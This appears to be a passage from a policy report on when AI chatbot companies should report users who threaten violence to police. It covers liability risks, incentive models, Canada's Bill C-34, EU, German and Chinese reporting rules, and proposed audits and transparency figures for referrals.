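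Florida sued OpenAI in June for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, which is a different duty from reporting a user to the police. The state's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation into the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms before the 30 new complaints. Most of them are about what a chatbot said, and only some are about what the company failed to report.

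### When the company reports the wrong person

None of the lawsuits made public so far seems to come from a user whom an AI company mistakenly reported to the police. Such a user could bring several claims, but each has a serious weakness.

The obvious legal risk of reporting a user is a defamation suit, because telling the police that someone plans a murder damages that person's reputation. California used to protect nearly all reports to the police. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank wrongly suspected a customer of trying to cash a counterfeit check and called the police, who handcuffed her. The state's supreme court held that she could not sue the bank over the call unless she could prove malicious prosecution. The legislature has since removed the protection for anyone who knows that a report is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true, but the law still protects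 honest mistakes.

The company takes less risk if it forwards Marek's exact words than if it summarizes them, because he will find it hard to call a report false when it consists of his own words. Anthropic gave the San Francisco police a summary. If the messages of the user it reported were much milder than that summary, he has at least part of a claim, though he would still have to show that Anthropic knew the summary was wrong or didn't care whether it was.

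A user who sues for a privacy violation under the Stored Communications Act could recover at least $1,000. The claim fails if the company honestly believed there was an emergency, and it may also fail if the Act does not cover chatbots. A false arrest claim usually fails if the company gave the police information and let them decide whether to make an arrest.

Contract claims may be more promising. A user reported for conduct well below OpenAI's published threshold could argue that the company broke a promise, though OpenAI would point to the broader clauses in its privacy policy. Terms of service also often cap damages or require private arbitration, so few claims would reach a jury.

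In September 2026, two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action over the human review that comes before a referral. They accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about privacy while outside contractors read their conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they win, companies may become more open about human review or do less of it.

For now, companies seem to hold back from reports that could harm users mainly out of conscience and concern about publicity. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm leading the Tumbler Ridge suits, cites OpenAI's statement that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The firm presents this as a poor excuse. Such distress is a real harm, but the company would rarely have to pay damages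 for it.

### The protection banks have

Banks have even more protection from liability for reporting, because a federal safe harbor covers their suspicious activity reports. Courts disagree about whether this protection requires good faith. The Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), but the Second Circuit declined to add that requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). Congress has also shielded companies that report child sexual abuse material, except when they act recklessly or with malice.

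No similar federal immunity covers a report that a user has threatened to kill someone. A provider has to rely on the emergency exception and on state rules that protect honest reports to the police, which together already give it a fair amount of protection. Extending the New York version of the banks' immunity to AI providers would protect them much more, because a company could report a critic out of spite without facing a lawsuit.

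### How unequal penalties affect a provider

Takáts's model explains why fines for missed crimes produce too many reports, but AI providers, unlike banks, can also choose not to look for crimes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 users have written something alarming and one of them is planning an attack. Making a report costs the provider $1,000, and having someone read a conversation carefully costs $50. If the provider scans its users' conversations and fails to report the attacker, the victims' families will win $10 million. If it never scans, the families have only a 5% chance of winning that much, because they would have to persuade a court that the provider should have been scanning. Careful reviewers would report ten users, with a 90% chance that the attacker is among them.

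| Provider's policy | Harmless users reported | Expected cost to the provider | Cost if each wrongly reported user wins $5,000 | Cost if an honest mistake after careful review costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never scan | 0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Report all 1,000 unread | 999 | $1.0 million | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Read all 1,000 and report ten | About 9 | $1.06 million | $1.11 million | $0.16 million |

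Under the original penalties, never scanning costs the provider the least and careful review costs the most, even though careful review finds the attacker nine times out of ten and sends the police to very few harmless people. If courts became tougher on companies that don't scan, and the families' chance of winning rose to 20%, never scanning would cost $2 million and reporting everyone would become the cheapest option.

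Letting wrongly reported users sue makes it very expensive for the provider to flood the police with reports. It also makes careful review slightly more expensive, so the provider still saves money by not scanning. In this example, careful review becomes the cheapest policy only when the penalty for an honest mistake falls. The families of people killed after such a mistake would then receive $1 million instead of $10 million.

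Real companies have other reasons to scan, such as protecting their reputations and keeping their chatbots from helping murderers. But the Tumbler Ridge cases show the incentive not to scan. The families can allege that OpenAI knew about the danger because its software flagged the account and its staff read the conversations. If the company had never checked, they would have had little to sue over except what the chatbot said.

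## Choosing a legal duty and checking that it works

A legislature can set a rule in advance, while a court can only decide the cases in front of it, and the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may take years to produce a rule. The legislature could leave reporting voluntary but make providers publish their criteria for reporting, or it could require them to report the dangers they find, keep records, or monitor their users.

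### Four kinds of duty

Under a voluntary rule, Marek's provider still decides whether to call the police, but it has to publish the kinds of cases it reports and follow that policy. OpenAI published its threshold in April 2026, though no law required it. US consumer-protection law already lets the FTC act against a company that breaks a published promise, but a company can avoid that risk by making its promise too vague to break.

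If the provider had a duty to report what it finds, it would have to report Marek once its staff concluded that he was dangerous. California's legislature passed a related rule in SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

A provider that never looks at users' conversations will find nothing to report. De Mello Barreto compares this to WhatsApp, where encryption keeps Meta from finding the kind of child abuse images that it reports from public Facebook feeds. Lawmakers could apply the duty only after an employee has read the conversation, as Lior suggests for lawsuits, but that would give companies a reason to hire fewer people to read conversations.

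A duty to keep records would do little to protect Marek's manager, because storing messages doesn't warn anyone. It would mostly help detectives after a shooting. De Mello Barreto would limit such records to specific high-risk patterns and require officials to use legal process to see them. Records of the provider's own decisions would be more useful for checking whether reporting works. They would show which employee read the conversation, what that employee concluded and why, and they would reveal much less about users than years of chats do.

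Only a duty to monitor stops providers from choosing not to look. It is also the most intrusive option, and in the United States it could make the resulting evidence unusable in court. De Mello Barreto suggests forbidding companies to send the government unflagged conversations in bulk, having independent boards watch for gradual expansion of the monitoring, and letting people sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data. These safeguards were designed for biological and cyber misuse, where software can look for a narrower set of signs than it would need for murder.

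A provider could obey any of these rules and still fail to protect the manager:

| Duty | What the provider must do | How it could comply and still fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria | State which cases it reports, and follow that | Publish criteria that almost no case meets |
| Report what it finds | Report Marek if staff conclude he is dangerous | Stop scanning, or leave flagged conversations unread |
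| Keep records | Store his messages or the reviewer's decision | Store everything and read nothing |
| Monitor | Scan his messages for threats | Run a crude scanner and send police everything it flags |

### What Canada's Bill C-34 requires

Canada may soon adopt a mix of these duties. Its government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 drew the most attention, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), also contains detailed rules for chatbots.

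Those rules cover any widely used chatbot that can simulate a lasting human relationship, such as a friendship. ChatGPT and Claude would probably qualify, even though most people use them for other things. The cabinet would decide how many users a service needs before the rules apply, and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The bill exempts private messages between people on social networks, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

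If Marek typed that his manager would not see the end of the month, section 51 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to a crisis service. The service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let him talk to a human. OpenAI announced a partly similar change in October. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. An interruption could help a man who half hopes that someone will stop him. But a calm planner would learn from it that he had been detected, and he might finish planning elsewhere.

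Section 17 would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what it should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This standard is low, since almost any angry man with a gun poses some risk, and it does not require the risk to be imminent. The regulator could recommend a stricter one. It would first have to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, and give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons if it rejected a recommendation.

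Each company would also have to file a "digital safety plan" and publish a version of it. The plan would have to describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any," so a company could have none. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the name of each agency notified and the circumstances. The published version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation. Companies could also withhold confidential commercial or technical information, and some might try to withhold their criteria for that reason. Even so, Canadians would learn more from these plans than from OpenAI's single quarterly total.

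The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with C$20 billion in revenue could pay C$600 million, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Defying one of the regulator's orders could cost C$20 million or 5% of revenue. But a company would not break the law merely by failing to call the police, because the guidelines are not binding. If its chatbot failed to interrupt one conversation, the company could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care. That defense should reduce the pressure that leads banks to report almost everything.

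Section 52 lets the regulator make binding rules on how companies must respond when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. Those rules could arguably include a duty to tell the police, which would make reporting compulsory. The bill specifically requires the regulator to take the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations into account for the guidelines, but not for these binding rules. If Parliament wants reporting to stay voluntary for now, it should say so in section 52.

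### Whether the bill means monitoring

Readers of the bill disagree about whether companies would have to monitor conversations. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a law firm's summary, treats the bill as imposing no duty to search for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which wants Parliament to reject the bill, says the chatbot rules require "large-scale monitoring of private conversations."

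Both are partly right. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search for "harmful content," but the bill defines that term as seven kinds of material, such as incitement to violence. A user's remark about wanting to die does not fit any of them, so section 12 does not clearly limit the duty to interrupt. A chatbot cannot interrupt the right conversations unless software checks all of them, but that software can be the chatbot itself, which already processes every message. Section 51 does not require an employee to read the conversation or the company to keep it.

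The greater threat to privacy may come from section 25, which makes companies keep all the records needed to determine whether they are complying. A cautious company could decide that this means keeping every conversation. The regulator can exempt some types of record and set time limits, and it should do so before the duty begins.

### Whether companies would report too much

The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will interpret the safety plans as encouragement to report sensitive conversations. The police might then receive material they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

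This seems plausible, because most of the bill's pressure is toward reporting. Users would get a tool for complaining that a company had ignored someone's threat, but not for complaining that it had reported a joke to the police. The government would also have to begin a review of the law within three years and recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. The review would have to analyze how well companies' measures ensure that threats reach the police, but it would not have to count mistaken reports, so a company that reported every angry user would do well in it.

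People who want a firm duty also have a good argument, because under the bill OpenAI's leaders could have made the same decision about Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without breaking the law. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes two safety advocates who think the bill needs more work, one of whom, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, said its effectiveness would depend on the details. A firm duty would work best when a user has named a victim and obtained a weapon, since few people would dispute that the police should know. In ambiguous cases, a firm duty would mostly give companies another reason to report when in doubt.

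Canada's constitution may limit the reporting duty Parliament can impose. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's official statement on how the bill affects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, was presented on October 19. It lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved, but it is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional. Hannaford cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that police need a warrant to get a customer's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider is willing to reveal it. The police had asked for the information in that case, whereas a chatbot company would volunteer it. But a company's reports become harder to call voluntary as the state specifies more precisely when to report.

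The bill is still before a House of Commons committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that the committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has since appeared before the committee and cited Tumbler Ridge, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Geist also quotes an opposition politician who said the government itself estimates that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, companies may have no official guidelines on calling the police until 2028.

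### Duties in the European Union, Germany and China

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely. The company must provide all the relevant information it has, which is much more than the minimum Cheon and colleagues would allow. If it cannot tell which country is concerned, it can inform Europol or the police in the country where it is based.

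Marek's message would probably trigger this duty if his chatbot counts as a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history fits that definition fairly well, because Marek can return to it and delete it. The company could argue that it stores his words only to generate replies, and that people do not use a chatbot for storage. A temporary chat that disappears when he closes it would be even harder to call hosting. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports the company published under the Act, so OpenAI seems to accept that the Act covers at least some of what it does. Until a court decides, a provider with European users would be wise to assume that saved chats count as hosting.

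Article 18 does not solve the problem of companies that choose not to look for dangerous users. The Act's preamble states that it gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. The Act also does not require companies to publish figures on Article 18 reports, so Europeans cannot easily find out how often companies make them.

Germany had tried a broader duty. From February 2022, large social networks had to report a post to the federal police if a user had complained about it, the network had removed it, and it showed signs of a listed crime, such as a death threat. The report had to include the author's name and IP address if the network had them. The federal police expected about 250,000 reports a year. Google and Meta challenged the duty in court before it began, and in March 2022 a court in Cologne provisionally ruled in their favor, because EU law generally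 leaves the regulation of such companies to the country where they are based, which for both is Ireland. Germany repealed the duty in 2024, after the EU's own rule had taken over. The duty was therefore never fully tested, but its rules on notifying users were better than any that AI companies have adopted. Four weeks after reporting a post, the network had to inform the person who wrote it, unless the police ordered a delay.

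China's duty is much broader and applies even when no one is in danger. Under Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must act against the account, for example by warning the user or suspending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. Because criticizing the government can be a crime in China, this procedure can be used to find dissidents as well as to stop murderers.

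| Rule | What leads to a report | Is the report compulsory? | Does the rule require telling the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Suspected risk of death or serious injury | No, unless later regulations require it | No |
| EU, Article 18 | Suspected crime threatening life or safety | Yes, for hosting services | No |
| Germany, 2022–2024 | A removed post showing signs of a listed crime | Yes, for large social networks | Yes, after four weeks |
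| China, Article 14 | Any illegal use of the service | Yes | No |

### American bills and the prosecutors' letter

US legislators have focused on protecting children and people at risk of suicide. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and warned that companies could face rules that differ from state to state. New York and California already require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how often they issue such referrals. Neither state's law specifies when a company should call the police about a violent user. A prominent federal proposal, the GUARD Act of 2025, aims mainly to keep minors away from AI companions.

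California also passed SB 53, which replaced SB 1047. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt. Those incidents include the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, if people are hurt as a result, but not a user telling a chatbot that he will shoot his manager.

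The prosecutors' letter of December 3, 2026, doesn't create a legal duty either, but companies may treat its requests as mandatory, much as banks treated FinCEN's suggestion about repeat reports. De Mello Barreto warns that without clear legal limits, companies may give the government more than they have to. Prosecutors could reduce that risk by stating which requests are optional and asking companies to count mistaken reports as well as missed ones.

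### Figures that outsiders need

Under any of these laws, outsiders need to be able to tell whether the company's reports are any good. OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is little help by itself, because an excellent system or a terrible one could produce it. Rijo reports that one of the two news stories OpenAI offered as support was about cyberstalking in Florida, so the total may cover more than planned killings.

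OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized examples and "relevant data," but the company has not said which data. These seven figures would be the most useful:

| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged for violence | How many users the software treats as suspicious | It can rise because of a shooting in the news or a new cutoff |
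| Cases that staff reviewed | Whether people really decide | A reviewer may spend ten seconds on each |
| Referrals, by country, agency and kind of danger | Whether reporting stays limited to violence | A total of one or two in a small country could identify someone |
| What the police found | How often the company was right | Police may not reply, and a visit may itself prevent an attack |
| Referrals the company now considers mistaken | Whether it learns from its errors | A company that never checks will find none |
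| Time from the first alarming message to the report | Whether warnings arrive early enough | An average can hide a few very late ones |
| Attackers later found to have used the service | What the company missed | It depends on police examining the attacker's accounts |

The time taken to report should be divided into stages, because delays at different stages have different remedies. Better software can flag users sooner, and more weekend reviewers can shorten the wait after a flag. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which stage delayed its report in San Francisco.

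Data on the outcomes of referrals are the most important and the hardest to get. Suppose a company makes 400 referrals in six months. The police find evidence of a real plan in 60 cases and no danger in 120, and the other 220 are unclear or unanswered. The share of correct referrals could be anywhere from 15%, if all 220 were harmless, to 70%, if all were dangerous. The company could truthfully announce that a third of the resolved cases were real, but readers would learn very little from this about the 220 unresolved ones.

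If its staff then phoned the officers, bringing the totals to 95 real plans, 245 harmless users and 60 unresolved cases, the range would narrow to 24–39%. That would be precise enough to show whether a new threshold had made reports better or worse. A regulator should therefore require companies to publish the number of unresolved cases and help them get answers from the police.

### Auditing the misses

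Missed plots are too rare for a company to find by reading a random sample of all conversations, but auditors can concentrate on those that scored just below the cutoff, where missed cases are most likely. Suppose there were 100,000 of these in six months, and auditors read 3,000 at random and found three that the company should have reported. Their best estimate would be 100 missed cases among the 100,000, although with so few found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. Even a rough estimate like this is much more informative than waiting for attacks.

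They can also plant test conversations. Specialists in threat assessment could write 200 realistic ones and enter them through ordinary-looking accounts. If the software flagged 170, it would have caught 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Someone at the company would have to know about the tests so that a reviewer doesn't send police after an invented person. The result depends on whether the specialists write like real attackers.

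The main objection to audits is that more strangers read private conversations, including those of people the company had rightly not reported. Auditors can reduce the harm by working on the company's premises, with names removed, and by reading no more than the sample requires. Audits may also reveal enough about the system to help people evade it, so the detailed results should go to the regulator and only the error rates to the public.

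An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The EU requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but lets them choose the auditor. It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and the company to pay. Outside researchers could not do the auditor's job under Bill C-34, which would let approved researchers request company data but bar companies from giving them the circumstances of any report to the police. Employees might still help, since the bill would let them ask the regulator to keep information they provide confidential. If reviewers believed that executives had overruled them, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege happened, they could tell the regulator, which would have the power to investigate.

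### Notice, appeal, deletion and reuse

Users cannot correct a mistaken report if they don't know about it. But telling them could ruin an investigation or enrage a stalker. Germany's rule suggests a reasonable approach, in which the company would tell the user after a fixed period, such as four weeks, unless the police asked for more time and gave a reason. A judge should have to approve any delay of more than a few months, since otherwise officers could postpone notice forever. The notice should never reveal whom the police warned.

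Under Bill C-34, a chatbot user whom a company reports to the police as a possible killer has no right to be told, to respond or to ask for another decision. Strangely, the bill gives all three rights to a person whose post a social network hides because it may be an intimate image shared without consent.

An appeal cannot undo a police visit, but it can stop further harm. If the company was wrong, it should restore the account, tell every agency it contacted that it has withdrawn its suspicion, and mark its records so that the same message does not lead to another report. Appeals should cost little, since even OpenAI makes so few referrals. There is a real risk that they could teach attackers what to avoid saying, but the user already knows what he wrote, and the company can explain its decision without revealing which signals its software uses.

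Deletion protects people from being judged by old words that no longer mean anything. But if the company deletes everything, auditors cannot check its decisions and an accused user may lose the chatbot replies that would help his defense. The company could instead seal the conversation and the reviewer's notes, so that only auditors, courts and the user can open them. It could delete them once any court case and the period for appeals have ended. The unrelated chats it examined could be deleted much sooner.

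Limits on reuse are more difficult. De Mello Barreto's limit on police use, applied strictly to violent threats, would make an officer ignore a confession of child abuse in the same conversation. A better rule would let a judge approve other uses when someone else is in serious danger, but still forbid officers to use the conversation for minor drug offenses or immigration checks. The company should face similar limits. Its sales staff don't need to know which users it reported, and it should not give those users' names to employers or insurers.

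### A checklist for regulators

A regulator could put these questions to a provider once a year, and ask for documents instead of assurances.

1. Can an ordinary reader tell from the published criteria whether the company would report a violent short story, a vague threat, or a named victim and a purchased gun? Does its privacy policy agree with those criteria?
2. For 50 referrals that the regulator picks at random, can the company show which employee read which messages, when, and why they decided to report?
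3. Did each report include the threatening messages, their times and the chatbot's replies, and leave out private matters unrelated to the danger?
4. How long did each stage take in the slowest tenth of cases, and who was on duty at night and on weekends?
5. Did the company ask the police about the outcome of every referral, and how many cases remain unresolved?
6. What did the latest planted tests and the sample from just below the cutoff show? For every known attacker who used the service, did the software flag the account, and what did staff decide?
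7. If a reviewer makes an honest mistake, does the company treat a needless report as seriously as a missed one?
8. When someone threatens the company or its executives, does a person outside the security team decide whether the threat is credible?
9. Has the company told users about past reports once it was safe to do so, and what did it do for those it had reported by mistake?
10. Which records has it deleted on schedule, and has anyone used a reported conversation for another purpose?
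11. Has the company started reporting any new kind of conduct since the last check, and did it announce the change first?

If a company cannot answer the second question, its answers to most of the others are unreliable. The regulator should order the company to fix its records and should not trust any of its totals until it has done so.
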